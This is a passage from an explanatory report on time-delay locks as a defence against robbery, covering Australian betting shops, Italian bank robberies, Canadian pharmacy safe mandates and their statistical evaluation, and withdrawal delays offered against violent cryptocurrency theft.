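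| Year | Measure introduced late that year | Betting-shop robberies | Bank robberies | Firearm robberies of all commercial premises | Average haul from a betting shop (1979 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | | 40 | 35 | 303 | 100 |
| 1980 | Time-locked cash boxes | 47 | 44 | 343 | 45 |
| 1981 | A$500 limit in each cash drawer | 20 | 40 | 273 | 25 |
| 1982 | | 16 | 60 | 304 | 28 |
| 1983 | | 11 | 104 | 400 | 23 |
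| 1984 | | 14 | 96 | 295 | 93 |
| 1985 | | 16 | 86 | 324 | 39 |
| 1986 | | 10 | 81 | 400 | 18 |
| 1987 | Time locks on main safes | 28 | 129 | 437 | 119 |
| 1988 | | 14 | 61 | 262 | 91 |

The most informative year is 1981, when the shops had the cash boxes but, until late in the year, no limit on the drawers. Betting-shop robberies fell by 57 percent that year, compared with 9 percent for bank robberies and 20 percent for firearm robberies of all commercial premises, including betting shops. This is the best evidence from shops that a timed lock by itself can reduce robberies, but it covers a single year and follows an unusually bad one.

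Even if the boxes caused the whole drop, they may have worked just by reducing how much robbers could take, rather than by making them afraid of being caught while waiting. A robber who means to leave within two minutes can't get money held behind a longer delay. Clarke and McGrath treat all three measures as ways of reducing cash, and they do not report how long the locks made people wait. Staff used the boxes while selling bets, so the locks were probably time-delay locks despite their name.

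The effect of the new main safes is harder to judge. Betting-shop robberies halved in 1988, but Clarke, Field and McGrath (1991), in *Target Hardening of Banks in Australia and Displacement of Robberies*, found that robberies of every type of target fell across the state that year, including shops and petrol stations outside the scheme. Police had cracked down on known robbers after the murder of two officers, although the researchers doubted that this explained the whole decline. They found little sign that bank robbers had moved on to softer targets.

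There was only one betting-shop robbery in the first half of 1989, and it netted A$5. Clarke and McGrath suggest that criminals had needed time to hear about the new safes. Robberies of commercial premises overall were falling much more slowly by then, so the general decline does not explain this result, but six months is a short period.

The boxes cost A$360,000, and Clarke and McGrath roughly estimated that they had saved about A$250,000 more than that by the end of 1986. They assumed that without the boxes, robberies would have followed the trend elsewhere and hauls would have stayed at their 1979–80 level. They also attributed any savings from the limit on the drawers to the boxes.

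In Florida, however, a 1988 study cited by Clarke and McGrath found that convenience stores with signs announcing a drop safe or time-release safe were robbed as often as stores without them. Stores may put up such signs because they have already been robbed, which would hide a real benefit, but the signs did not keep all robbers away.

Later research has not separated the effect of delay from that of other measures. Casteel and Peek-Asa (2000), in *Effectiveness of Crime Prevention Through Environmental Design (CPTED) in Reducing Robberies*, reviewed 26 studies, of which only the Southland experiment assigned stores at random. Programmes that combined several measures reduced robberies by 30 to 84 percent. The review puts time-release safes and drop safes in one category, and most of the programmes that used them also changed lighting, training or cash handling.

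British bookmakers included time-delayed safes in a 2010 safety code. An article on PoliticsHome credits the code with helping to give betting shops one of the lowest levels of crime, but the code also covers door locks, cameras and cash limits.

### Robbers who waited

Some robbers accept the delay and take control of the building until it ends. According to *Bologna*, a notice from the Italian State Police, a gang from Palermo restrained staff and customers in banks in and around Bologna until the timed tills and cash machines opened. Police attributed at least five robberies between May and October 2016 to the gang's six members and caught three of them during a robbery that October.

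Blitz Quotidiano reported that two men with pistols held four bank employees in Turin for about 50 minutes while emptying all the timed tills. They left on foot with €157,000, nearly ten times the average haul in the Italian study. By the break-even formula, the median robber in that study would have waited about 27 minutes for half of that sum. These two may have had less to lose than most robbers or thought the risk was low.

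Robbers can also lower the risk by choosing when to arrive. Blitz Quotidiano reported that three armed men in Rome followed a bank manager inside before opening time. They made the other employees sit on the floor as they arrived for work, and left with €177,000 after the time-controlled safe opened at nine o'clock. Every employee who might have called the police had become a hostage. A delay deters robbers because somebody may turn up while they wait, so it deters them much less if they can capture whoever does.

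Not every long robbery involves a timed safe. In June 2015 three unarmed robbers held nine people in a Bologna bank for an hour and took €100,000, but ANSA's *Bank heist without arms in Bologna* doesn't explain why they stayed that long.

Even robbers who are willing to wait will only wait so long. In Milan, three men seized a deputy bank manager who was driving his daughter and her friend to school, and forced him to open the branch. According to Blitz Quotidiano, they waited for a cash van, but it was late. Eventually they had the vault opened and left with €127,000 and some jewellery.

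Kidnappers can do most of their waiting somewhere safer than a bank. The Associated Press reported that in Florida in 2010, three men broke into a bank teller's home and held him and his father for several hours. They strapped a suspected bomb to the teller's chest. Two of them drove him to his branch before it opened and sent him in for cash, while the third stayed with the father. The branch manager called the police, but all three men escaped without entering the bank.

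The report does not mention a time lock, but the method would work against one. A gang that cannot open the vault at midnight can hold an employee's family until morning and send the employee in when the lock releases. Sargent's lock made it pointless to force someone to reveal a combination at night, but it gave a patient gang a reason to keep its hostages longer. Few people visit a private house at night, so the risk of capture per minute is much lower than in a bank, and a longer delay adds little risk. Owners of cryptocurrency face the same problem when attackers hold them at home.

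### Danger to staff

The main objection to a delay is that it keeps a frightened employee and an armed robber together for longer. The former robbers in Crow and Bull's study advised clerks to keep a robbery "short and smooth" because a robber becomes more nervous, and more likely to shoot, as time passes. This judgement came from experience, but violence was too rare for the experiment to test it.

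Research on injuries gives the objection some support. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's guide *The Problem of Robbery of Convenience Stores*, robbers sometimes hurt clerks because they mistake nervousness or hesitation for resistance. A clerk who explains that the safe will not open for ten minutes could easily seem to be resisting. The guide also cites research suggesting that limits on cash and escape routes can push robbers to take greater risks, leading to more injuries.

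A delay's overall effect on staff safety depends on both the number of robberies and the risk of injury in each. Crow and Bull had injury records for 377 robberies of Southland's stores in 1974, and 20 of those robberies, or 5.3 percent, caused an injury. If a delay prevented 30 percent of robberies, staff would be worse off only if the risk in each remaining robbery rose above about 7.6 percent. If it prevented none, any increase in the risk would leave them worse off.

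The available studies do not show which of these is closer to the truth. In Casteel and Peek-Asa's review, injuries fell by a median of 61 percent after prevention programmes, but studies that counted killings found no fall. Few of the programmes centred on a delay, and some of the fall in injuries would have happened anyway. In a small trial among liquor stores in Santa Monica, California, injuries fell by 86 percent in the stores that took part and by 51 percent in those that did not.

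None of these studies counted how often robbers leave when staff tell them about a timer, though such a count would help more. News reports cannot replace it, because they usually cover a robber who holds four people for fifty minutes but rarely one who walks out after thirty seconds. The Italian cases show that some robbers will wait, but we can't tell from them how many.

Staff are probably safest when a robber can check the delay for himself, as the leader at Great Barrington did. Crow and Bull warned shops against bluffing with false signs for the same reason. Staff turnover was so high that word of a false sign would soon get out, and a robber who had learned to ignore such signs might then beat a clerk elsewhere who really could not open the safe.

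## Time-delay safes in Canadian pharmacies

Several Canadian provinces have ordered every pharmacy to keep its narcotics in a time-delay safe. The results are better evidence about delay than the betting-shop figures, because thousands of pharmacies adopted the same minimum wait around a known date and police counted robberies before and after. The robbers mostly wanted opioids such as oxycodone and morphine, which they could sell.

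In each province, the order to use time-delay safes came from the college that licenses pharmacists and regulates pharmacies. British Columbia's college issued its order first, on September 15, 2015. The College of Pharmacists of British Columbia's *Time-delay safes across BC to reduce pharmacy robberies* (2015) reports that the average pharmacy robbery takes under two minutes and some take less than 35 seconds. Robbers used weapons in 92 percent of cases.

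Alberta gave its existing pharmacies until July 1, 2022 to install time-delay safes, according to the Alberta College of Pharmacy's *Time-delayed safes are working* (2023). Ontario's pharmacy college approved its rule in March 2023. By April 2024, all of Ontario's roughly 4,900 pharmacies had reported using the safes, according to the Ontario Association of Chiefs of Police's *Time-delayed safes for securing narcotics now fully implemented*. Saskatchewan and Manitoba have similar rules.

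### The rules

The Ontario College of Pharmacists' policy requires the safe to be solid metal, and either fixed in place or too heavy to remove easily. The delay must be at least five minutes, and the college bans override codes, keys and any other way around it. Staff may open the door only to fill a prescription, count stock, return stock or put away a delivery. The pharmacy must post the college's signs at every public entrance and where patients approach the counter.

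Each rule prevents one way a robber could avoid the wait. Without an override, threatening the pharmacist cannot make the safe open sooner. A robber who could carry the safe away could wait somewhere out of danger for it to open. A safe left open causes no delay, and Edmonton detective David Green calls it just "a cupboard" in the Alberta College of Pharmacy's *An effective deterrent* (2022).

The Ontario College of Pharmacists' *Time-Delayed Safes* explains that the signs are meant to stop robbers before they come in. Even pharmacies that stock no narcotics must install a safe. James Morrison, who chaired the college's board, wrote that police had said from the beginning that the plan would work only if everyone took part. A robber who knows that some pharmacies have no safe has a reason to keep trying, and he may not believe the sign at a pharmacy that has one.

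Ontario lets pharmacies keep some drugs outside the safe. Prescriptions ready for collection can stay on the shelf, and narcotics that need cooling go in a locked refrigerator. A robber who demands these drugs doesn't have to wait for the safe to open.

British Columbia requires pharmacies to have security cameras and motion sensors as well as safes and signs. Pharmacies that close while the shop around them stays open must also have alarms and physical barriers. These other measures make it harder to tell what the safes achieved there.

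### Why five minutes

According to the Ontario Pharmacists Association's *Time-delay Safes in Community Pharmacies*, British Columbia, Alberta and Saskatchewan all set a minimum delay of five minutes before Ontario did. Five minutes is more than twice as long as the average robbery. The College of Pharmacists of British Columbia, which took advice from Vancouver police, argued that lengthening a theft from "mere seconds to well over five minutes" would make robbers much more likely to be caught.

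However, as with the Italian bank robbers, these short stays do not show how long a robber would have waited for a safe to open. At the hazard rate in Italian banks, a five-minute wait would carry only about a 7 percent risk of capture. By the break-even formula, that wait would deter a robber only if the drugs were worth less than about 8 percent of the loss he would suffer if caught.

The delay may work better than this suggests if a pharmacist can set off a silent alarm and police are close by. Ontario's policy advises that some pharmacies may need longer delays, depending on their location and how quickly police respond.

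A longer minimum delay would also make staff and patients wait longer each time the safe is opened, and staff would be more tempted to leave the door open. Pharmacy Connection, the Ontario college's magazine, suggests preparing several narcotic prescriptions together and setting a timer as a reminder that the safe is ready.

### The British Columbia study

The most careful study of these rules is *An evaluation of bylaw and policy changes on pharmacy robberies*, by Andresen, Mann and colleagues (2019). They used monthly police counts of pharmacy robberies from 2001 for Vancouver and 2006 for three other regions, up to April 2017. They tested whether the number of robberies, or its trend, changed in September 2015.

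Their method was negative binomial regression, which suits counts of rare events that vary a lot from month to month. In outline, the model is:

**log(expected robberies) = a + b × P + c × M + controls**

*P* is 0 before the rules and 1 afterwards, so *b* measures the immediate change. *M* counts the months since the rules began, so *c* measures the change in trend. The model also controls for the existing trend, the season and the number of days in the month. For Vancouver, *b* was −1.781. Raising *e* to that power gives 0.168, so robberies were 83 percent lower than the model would have predicted without the rules.

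The researchers ran this full model for each region, then removed the least significant variables one at a time to get a reduced model.

| Region | Full model | Reduced model |
|---|---|---|
| Vancouver | Immediate fall of 83% | Immediate fall of 94% |
| Rest of the Lower Mainland, around Vancouver | No significant change | Fall of about 20% a month |
| Interior | Fall of about 20% a month, significant only at the 10% level | Fall of about 19% a month, significant only at the 10% level |
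| Vancouver Island | No significant change | No significant change |

The standard errors of the Vancouver estimates imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 30 to 96 percent for the fall in the full model, and 80 to 98 percent in the reduced model. Removing variables according to their significance tends to make the remaining results look more certain than they are.

Vancouver Island had so few robberies that the full model's estimate of the immediate change is compatible with anything from a 96 percent fall to a thirtyfold rise, so the result does not show that the safes failed there. Andresen and colleagues also attribute the result to the low counts.

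A bigger problem is that Vancouver's robberies seem to have started falling in 2014, a year before the rules. The researchers attribute this to unusually high counts in April and July 2013, which made the following year look like a decline. They may be right, but the reduced model assumes that without the rules robberies would have kept rising by 2.6 percent a month, or about 36 percent a year. If robberies were already levelling off, that model's 94 percent estimate is too high. The full model allows the trend to change, so its estimate of 83 percent is probably safer.

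The new rules applied in every region, so the study has no true control group. The closest substitute is robbery in general, which had been falling for years in Vancouver and the Lower Mainland while pharmacy robberies rose. The general decline therefore doesn't explain why pharmacy robberies suddenly dropped in 2015. Local police leaders also told the researchers that no change in policing could explain the drop.

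Illicit fentanyl was also reaching British Columbia around this time, and dealers who could buy it cheaply may have had less reason to rob pharmacies. Andresen and colleagues reply that the opioid crisis spiked about a year after the rules, and that robbers would still have wanted the fentanyl that most pharmacies stocked. The timing supports their argument but doesn't rule out an earlier change in what dealers were buying.

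It is also unclear how many pharmacies had safes in September 2015. The later bylaw gave existing pharmacies three years to comply. The researchers used the launch date because the college told them that the vast majority had complied by then. But in January 2016 the BC Pharmacy Association complained of "confusion, delay, and substantial expense" in a letter to the college's registrar, *PPP-74 Bylaw* (2016). If many pharmacies were late, some of the immediate fall must have come from publicity or from robbers expecting safes that were not yet there. The college had advertised the safes in newspapers and on radio and television.

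The college paid for the study and employed one of its five authors. Another worked for the Vancouver police. According to the paper, the college had no part in the study's design or analysis. The researchers say they cannot claim that the rules caused the fall.

### Where the "94 percent" comes from

Regulators and pharmacists' groups in other provinces often say that British Columbia's rules cut pharmacy robberies by 94 percent. That figure matches the reduced model's estimate for the city of Vancouver, but Andresen and colleagues gave no such estimate for the province.

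The Alberta College of Pharmacy was already applying the number to British Columbia as a whole in January 2022, in an article explaining its new rule. The Ontario Pharmacists Association repeated the number a year later, citing that article. In September 2023, the Alberta college's *Safer pharmacies, safer communities* (2023) used it again, this time with a footnote to the study.

The Ontario police chiefs' association, citing CBC News, wrote that pharmacy robberies in British Columbia fell from 36 in 2013/2014 to two in 2016/2017. By coincidence, this is also a drop of 94 percent, but it compares only two years and does not account for trends.

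The college's early count for the province suggests a smaller fall. According to the College of Pharmacists of British Columbia's *DrugSafeBC Update* (2016), pharmacies reported 39 robberies in 2014, 41 between January and mid-September 2015, and 8 in the ten months after the launch. The monthly rate fell by about 83 percent from its 2015 level, or 75 percent from its 2014 level. In these counts, robberies were still rising across the province just before the launch, which is some evidence that the fall had not begun a year earlier.

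### Alberta and Ontario

Later mandates can show whether the same thing happened elsewhere. The table uses police figures reported by the Alberta college, by CTV News (2021) for Edmonton in 2020, and by Global News (2024) for Toronto. Some rows come from subtracting one published count from another.

| City | Period | Robberies | Approximate monthly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calgary | 2021 | 89 | 7.4 |
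| | January–June 2022 | 44 | 7.3 |
| | July–December 2022 | 14 | 2.3 |
| | January–late September 2023 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Edmonton | 2020 | 18 | 1.5 |
| | January–April 20, 2021 | 25 | 6.9 |
| | Rest of 2021 | 14 | 1.7 |
| | January–April 2022 | 10 | 2.5 |
| | May 2022–late March 2023 | 0 | 0 |
| | March 29–May 3, 2023 | 6 | 5 |
| Toronto | 2021 | 49 | 4.1 |
| | 2022 | 123 | 10.3 |
| | January–early April 2023 | 60 | 18 |
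| | Rest of 2023 | 34 | 3.9 |
| | January–early April 2024 | 10 | 3 |

Regulators usually act when robberies are unusually frequent, and robberies tend to fall after such a period whatever regulators do. This effect, called regression to the mean, could explain much of the fall in Edmonton. The Alberta College of Pharmacy's *Protect your pharmacy team members and patients* (2021) reported that the city had more robberies in the first 110 days of 2021 than in 2019 and 2020 combined. The rate then fell by three-quarters during the rest of that year, well before the deadline. The last robbery of 2022 was in April, also before the deadline, although new pharmacies already needed safes and the Rexall chain had begun fitting them in 2021.

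The evidence from Calgary is more convincing. Robberies there continued at the same rate for a year and a half, then fell by two-thirds in the six months after the deadline and almost stopped in 2023. If the peak was going to pass by itself at some point, it would be quite a coincidence for it to end in the month when the safes became compulsory.

Toronto's pharmacy robbery rate dropped sharply soon after the Ontario college approved its rule on March 21, 2023. That was early for the signs to have had an effect, since the Ontario Association of Chiefs of Police's *Signage highlighting the use of time-delayed safes to secure narcotics* (2023) announced in late November that pharmacies had begun to post them. Some pharmacies already had safes, and police had been recommending them since 2022, along with cameras and panic alarms, according to CTV News' *Special safes led to a dramatic drop in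 pharmacy robberies in Toronto* (2024). News of the mandate may also have persuaded robbers that they couldn't get the drugs.

Arrests may also have reduced robberies. According to headlines on Global News' *Pharmacy Robberies* page, police charged ten people, mostly youths, over more than two dozen Toronto pharmacy robberies, and three more youths over one week of robberies around the city in May 2023. When one group commits that many robberies, catching it can noticeably lower a city's total. The often-quoted 82 percent fall in Toronto compares early 2024 with the worst few months in the table, so it exaggerates the change from a normal year. Toronto had about three robberies a month in early 2024, only about a quarter below the 2021 rate.

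Pharmacy robberies rose and fell even more steeply in Peel Region, just west of Toronto. The Peel Regional Police's *Peel Police Crime Prevention Efforts Lead to Drop in Pharmacy Robberies* (2025) reports increases of 234 percent in 2021 and 400 percent in 2022, then falls of 59 percent in 2023 and 75 percent in 2024. Together the two falls amount to 90 percent, but the earlier rise was so large that Peel still had about 70 percent more pharmacy robberies in 2024 than in 2020.

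The same police force reported that 75 percent of attempted robberies in 2025, up to early November, had failed. So the signs had not deterred every robber, and a quarter of the attempts succeeded even though every pharmacy in Ontario had reported having a safe by April 2024.

British Columbia's college still required the safes and signs in 2026, more than ten years after it introduced them. Robberies continued, but *Pharmacy robberies* (Mui, 2023), an article for the province's pharmacy association, noted that they had dropped significantly since 2015. It also noted that more members had been asking about robberies in 2023.

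The mandates probably prevented a substantial share of robberies. British Columbia and Calgary provide the strongest evidence, because robberies there were rising or steady until the rules took effect. The size of the effect is uncertain, and none of the counts separate the effect of the wait from that of the signs, publicity and other security measures.

### Open safes and false declarations

All three of Calgary's pharmacy robberies in the first nine months of 2023 happened where staff had left the safe open. The police sergeant who reported this warned that people easily fall back into old habits once robberies become rare. In British Columbia, the college said that in the ten months after the launch there, no robber got narcotics from a pharmacy using its safe correctly.

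Inspectors in Ontario have found pharmacies breaking the rule in many ways. The Ontario College of Pharmacists' *Ensuring Compliance with the Time-Delayed Safes Policy* lists pharmacies with no safe, narcotics in drawers or on counters, override codes, delays shorter than five minutes and missing signs. Some managers had signed false declarations that they had a safe and signs. The college had asked pharmacies to confirm their compliance through these declarations, so the claim that all 4,900 pharmacies were using safes in April 2024 was probably too optimistic.

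The penalties seem mild for a rule that other pharmacies' safety depends on. The college's committee has required managers to take remedial training, appear for an oral caution, or both. The college also makes unannounced visits and charges for repeat inspections.

Signs were a particular weakness among independent pharmacies. Morrison wrote in 2024 that many of them had none, and that he often noticed signs missing in news photographs of robbed pharmacies. Robbers may have chosen pharmacies without signs, or missing signs may just have been common. Morrison did not compare the robbed pharmacies with ones that had not been robbed.

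### Does the wait make robbers more violent?

Pharmacists have worried since the first mandates about how robbers will react to the delay. Jakleen Abdelmalak, whose pharmacy in Mississauga was robbed twice in three days in 2022, told INsauga (*New safes meant to prevent drug robberies won’t stop everyone*, 2024) that robbers are already anxious when they enter, and that if the safe doesn't open, they may suspect the pharmacist has called the police. She expected the safes to help overall, but knew of other pharmacists who had been targeted even though they had the safes.

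In January 2024, four masked robbers entered a pharmacy in Oakville, Ontario, and demanded drugs and money from the safe. According to Global News' *Halton police arrest 4 teens after armed robbery at Oakville pharmacy* (2024), one held a gun to the manager's head, and they punched two other employees. The safe's time delay kept them from the narcotics, so they left with money and blood pressure drugs. After a car chase, police caught all four, three of whom were between 14 and 16.

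Three months earlier, during a pharmacy robbery in the same town, two men with a knife and a hammer left while the safe was still locked, after staff told them about the delay (Halton Regional Police, 2023).

Green, the Edmonton detective, said that time-delay safes had not led to more violence and that most robbers gave up and left. Morrison also wrote that there was no evidence of increased risk. Police see many robberies, so their impression deserves some weight, but neither man gave a count of injuries. Robbers had also used violence before the safes arrived, and Alberta's college reported in 2021 that some had tied up pharmacy staff.

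By the same arithmetic as for the Southland stores, a mandate that prevents 80 percent of robberies leaves staff as a group worse off only if each remaining robbery becomes more than five times as likely to injure someone. An increase that large should be noticeable even without good statistics, but a smaller one might go unnoticed while making robberies more dangerous for staff at the pharmacies that are still robbed.

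### Burglary, other goods and other provinces

Robbers who give up on pharmacy safes may turn to other crimes, most obviously burglary at night. Andresen and colleagues thought such a shift unlikely, but they could not check for it because they could not identify pharmacy burglaries across the province in British Columbia's police records.

A delay lock does little against a burglar who cuts the safe open or takes it away. Greg Wheeler, who owns three pharmacies in British Columbia, told Mui that his most damaging incidents had happened overnight, when burglars broke into safes and tried to steal a whole one. In May 2021 someone broke into one of his pharmacies and set it on fire, causing $400,000 in damage. These cases show that burglary continued under the rules, but they don't show that it increased.

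Burglary can also be profitable. KIRO 7's *Two Seattle-area men charged with string of pharmacy burglaries* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged two men in a 24-count indictment over nearly a year of break-ins in Washington State. One burglary yielded more than 24,000 doses of restricted drugs, worth over $37,000. It is not known whether the burglars would have robbed pharmacies in the daytime if the safes had been easier to open.

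Some robbers take other goods instead, as the teenagers in Oakville did. This reduces the supply of stolen opioids but may not spare the staff a robbery. A safe for narcotics also leaves the till as a target.

There is little sign that robbers moved from one province to another. Edmonton's surge came more than five years after British Columbia's mandate, and robberies in Peel more than tripled in 2021, before Alberta's deadline. Toronto's total jumped in 2022 as Alberta's fell, but Toronto is thousands of kilometres from Alberta, and many of the people police arrested around Toronto were teenagers, who are unlikely to have come from Calgary because pharmacies there had installed time-delay safes.

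Displacement within a city is more plausible, since a robber can easily drive past a pharmacy with a sign to one without a sign. A province-wide rule is meant to prevent this, and city totals for pharmacy robberies would not have fallen if robbers had only switched between pharmacies. But they could have switched to other kinds of shops, which those totals would not show.

### Walgreens and CVS

British Columbia's college justified its mandate partly with results from the United States. The pharmacy chain Walgreens introduced time-delay safes in 2009, and the college reported that the chain's robbery rate fell by 76 percent across 1,400 stores. It also reported that Walgreens robberies in Washington State fell from 24 to 3 within six months, but it did not say what period the 24 covered. If the 24 covered a full year and the 3 covered only six months, the rate fell by 75 percent rather than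 88 percent.

The pharmacy chain CVS began installing time-delay safes in its Indianapolis stores in 2015. CVS Health's *Preventing Pharmacy Diversion with Time Delay Safes* (2019) reports that robberies there fell by 70 percent and that the safes worked "in combination with other measures". By then, the company had installed them in more than 2,300 stores, all with prominent signs.

Neither chain compared its figures with those of similar stores that had no safes, and both companies have an interest in announcing success, partly to discourage robbers. CVS also chose Indianapolis because it had so many pharmacy robberies, so some decline was likely anyway. When CVS later extended the programme to another 20 states, it reported a smaller fall of 50 percent, according to the Ontario Pharmacists Association. A smaller fall would be expected if the Indianapolis result was partly due to starting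 at a peak, though the safes may also have prevented fewer robberies in places that had fewer to begin with.

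## Withdrawal delays against violence and extortion

A time-delay safe forces a pharmacy robber to wait in a shop that is open to the public, but attackers who want someone's cryptocurrency can wait out of sight in the owner's home, and they usually expect a much larger prize. Several companies that hold coins for customers now offer withdrawal delays of one day to three months as a defence. How well these delays deter attackers depends on how long the attackers are prepared to hold a person.

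### Who the attackers are

The term "wrench attack" comes from a web comic about using a $5 wrench, instead of hacking, to get someone's password. *Investigating Wrench Attacks* (Ordekian, Atondo-Siu and colleagues, 2024) is the first systematic study of such attacks on cryptocurrency owners. The researchers started with a list of news reports that the cryptocurrency expert Jameson Lopp maintains, added a few incidents from an online forum, and kept the 105 that fitted their definition. These took place between December 2014 and October 2023. They also interviewed ten victims and experts, who described 11 more attacks.

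Of the 105 attacks, 38 were mainly burglaries, 24 kidnappings, 23 robberies, 7 forcible confinements and 6 murders. The other seven were cases of blackmail, domestic abuse and fraud. Most attackers worked in groups and did not know the victim. The attackers got the coins, or a device or password that gave access to them, in 70 cases and failed in 29. The news reports did not give the outcome of the other six.

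Delays should work best against the robbers. Of the 23 robberies, 17 took place when people met to trade cryptocurrency in person. A robber in a car park cannot hold someone there until the next day, so he can take only what the victim can send at once. Even a short delay may be enough in such places. The banking app Revolut lets customers delay large transfers by 30 minutes, one hour or six hours when they are away from locations they have marked as trusted. This delay does not protect customers who are attacked at home if they have marked it as trusted.

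News reports miss most of the quieter cases. Victims told the police about only 2 of the 11 attacks described in the interviews. They often did not report an attack because they feared that identifying themselves as cryptocurrency owners would attract more attackers. People who knew the victim took part in 5 of the 11 attacks, a much higher share than in the news reports. Ten interviews are too few to show how common such attacks are, but they suggest that the published cases include too large a share of attacks by armed strangers and too small a share by former partners.

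### The counts for 2025 and 2026

The *2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report* by CertiK, which sells security services to the cryptocurrency industry, counts 72 attacks worldwide in 2025, up from 41 in 2024. Twenty-five of the 2025 attacks were kidnappings. CertiK used police reports and victims' public accounts, so it missed attacks that the police recorded as ordinary robbery and attacks that victims kept quiet. Some victims cannot go to the police because they hold undeclared or illegal money.

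CertiK's *Intel3D H1 2026 Wrench Attacks* (2026) reports 52 attacks in the first half of 2026, 33 of them in France. Home invasions rose from 1 in the same months of 2025 to 20, and kidnappings rose from 12 to 16. The two categories overlap, since attackers who break into a house may also hold the family there. According to The Block's *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026* (2026), the analytics firm Chainalysis would reclassify about six of its 2026 kidnappings as home invasions if it used other trackers' definitions.

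These counts miss many of the attacks that the French government records. The interior minister reported 77 physical attacks linked to cryptocurrency in the first half of 2026, up from 45 in the first half of 2025. CertiK counted 33 and 10 in France for the same periods. Its count more than tripled while the government's rose by 71 percent, so much of the apparent surge in CertiK's figures may come from better press coverage. The company has also raised its worldwide count for early 2025 from 37 to 39, and its 2026 figures will probably rise too as late reports come in.

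Estimates of the money involved differ even more. CertiK puts the total for the first half of 2026 at $124 million, but this includes unpaid ransoms and funds that authorities later froze. Chainalysis counted only what victims gave up and arrived at just over $30 million.

The attacks were concentrated early in the year, with 35 in the first quarter and 17 in the second. CertiK's *Security Dashboard* (2026), updated on November 21, lists one physical attack for October. The decline may be real, though late reporting could account for some of it.

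### What the services offer

Customers of the cryptocurrency app SwissBorg can choose a withdrawal delay of one to 90 days, according to SwissBorg's *Withdrawal Protection*. Xapo Bank's *Why is there a 48-hour delay?* describes a fixed two-day wait for bitcoin kept in the bank's vault, and gives stolen phones and coercion as the reasons. The exchange Backpack lets users delay withdrawals to new addresses. Its *Withdrawal Delay* presents this as protection against typing errors, malware and stolen passwords, and does not mention violence.

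Coinbase is closing its vault, which was one of the best-known withdrawal delays. According to Coinbase's *Vaults*, customers can no longer create vaults or add money to them. A new setting called transfer protection replaces them. It covers the whole account and can require a delay, several approvers or both, either for all transfers or only for those above an amount the customer chooses. Customers with at least $10,000 in a vault, and some with less, keep their old settings automatically. The others lose their delay unless they set up a new one.

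In May 2026 Binance introduced a lock that blocks all withdrawals to outside addresses for one to seven days (The Wire, 2026). The lock is closer to a time lock than to a withdrawal delay, because the owner has to switch it on before any attack and it ends at a preset time.

| Service | Wait | Who sets it | Who can cancel a withdrawal | Can the company skip the wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwissBorg | 1 to 90 days | Customer | Customer, in the app | No, according to the company |
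| Xapo Bank vault | 48 hours | Company | Customer, in the app | Unclear |
| Coinbase vault (closing) | 48 hours | Company | Customer, online | Unclear |
| Backpack | Varies | Customer | Customer, by writing to support | Possibly, if the customer asks |
| Binance lock | 1 to 7 days | Customer | No withdrawals to cancel | Only on orders from law enforcement |

The entry on Xapo's cancellations comes from Xapo Bank's *Can I cancel a transfer from the BTC Vault?*, and the last Binance entry comes from Traders Union's *Binance unveils Withdraw Protection, enabling time-locked withdrawal blocks in coercion scenarios*.

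An override matters more here than in a remote theft because the captors control the person who can request it. SwissBorg gives this as its reason for not offering one. Backpack tells customers with an urgent need to email its staff from their registered address and ask them to cancel the delay. The staff then check who owns the account, but a captor can force the real owner to pass that check. Binance lets customers decide in advance whether to allow early unlocking, and a captor can demand it from those who do.

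Exemptions can be as useful to an attacker as overrides. Backpack sends money immediately to any address that the customer saved for longer than the delay lasts. Many owners will have saved the address of their own wallet at home, so a captor could have the coins sent there and then force the owner to pass them on. SwissBorg delays all withdrawals to outside addresses but lets users send coins immediately to other customers who have proved their identity. A thief who used this route would need an account under a name known to the company, or would have to use someone else's.

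Customers can tolerate long withdrawal delays more easily if they can still trade during them. SwissBorg lets customers swap one cryptocurrency for another while they wait, so a 30-day delay does not stop them from selling when prices fall, but they lose quick access to the money for other purposes.

### Why a change to the delay must also wait

A withdrawal delay would be useless if an attacker could immediately switch it off. If an attacker changes a Backpack customer's 24-hour delay to 12 hours, the new setting takes effect only after the old 24 hours have run out. Withdrawals that the customer had already scheduled keep their original release times.

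To see why this works, let *D* be the old delay, *d* the new one and *w* the wait before the change takes effect. An attacker who leaves the setting alone gets the money after *D* hours. One who shortens it first gets the money after *w* + *d* hours. Shortening the delay gains the attacker nothing as long as:

**w + d ≥ D**

In the example, changing the setting first would take 24 + 12 = 36 hours, so the attacker could withdraw sooner by leaving the setting alone. A 12-hour wait for the change would have been enough to remove any advantage from making it. But if the attacker switches the delay off completely, *d* is zero and the change itself must wait the full 24 hours. Making every change wait out the old delay covers all these cases.

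At SwissBorg, too, switching off a withdrawal delay takes as long as the delay itself. SwissBorg suggests that someone going away for two weeks set a 14-day delay and immediately turn it off, which keeps the coins in place during the trip and restores instant withdrawals afterwards. The exchange Gemini imposes a seven-day wait on new addresses, and switching this off takes another seven days, according to its *What is Withdrawal Protection*. The custody company Onramp instead requires a video check and a fixed period of five business days, according to its *How do I deactivate a Guardian setting?*

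The rule protects only owners who notice the change. A gang that had hacked an account could turn the delay off, wait for the change to take effect and then force the owner to make an immediate withdrawal. Companies therefore need to notify owners of a change to the delay as prominently as they notify them of a withdrawal.

### Why captors have to stay

A robber has to be at the shop when a time-delay safe opens, but a pending cryptocurrency withdrawal completes without anyone present. Attackers could force the owner to start one, leave at once and receive the coins anywhere in the world. Their only reason to stay would be to stop the owner from cancelling the withdrawal as soon as they left. If the owner had no way to cancel, the delay would not add to the attackers' risk.

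Ordekian and colleagues found two attacks in which this ability to cancel mattered. Both victims gave in and started a transfer, but their exchanges held the transfers for 24 hours, and the victims had them stopped. The delays saved at least part of the money but did not deter the attackers, who had already threatened or hurt someone. Perhaps the attackers did not know about the delay or failed to think it through.

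Better-prepared attackers would prevent the owner from canceling the withdrawal. They could keep the owner locked up, or leave with a relative and threaten to hurt that person if the money did not arrive. Chainalysis found that attackers targeted the owner's family or acquaintances in 25 to 30 percent of cases by early 2026, and in over 40 percent of cases in France, The Block reported.

If someone outside the house could also cancel a withdrawal, holding the owner would no longer guarantee the payout. Coinbase's group vaults required several people to approve a withdrawal, but Coinbase's *Setting up a vault* says that only the main account holder could cancel it. An approver who learned of a kidnapping after approving the withdrawal would have had to rely on the company's staff to stop it.

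### How long captors have waited

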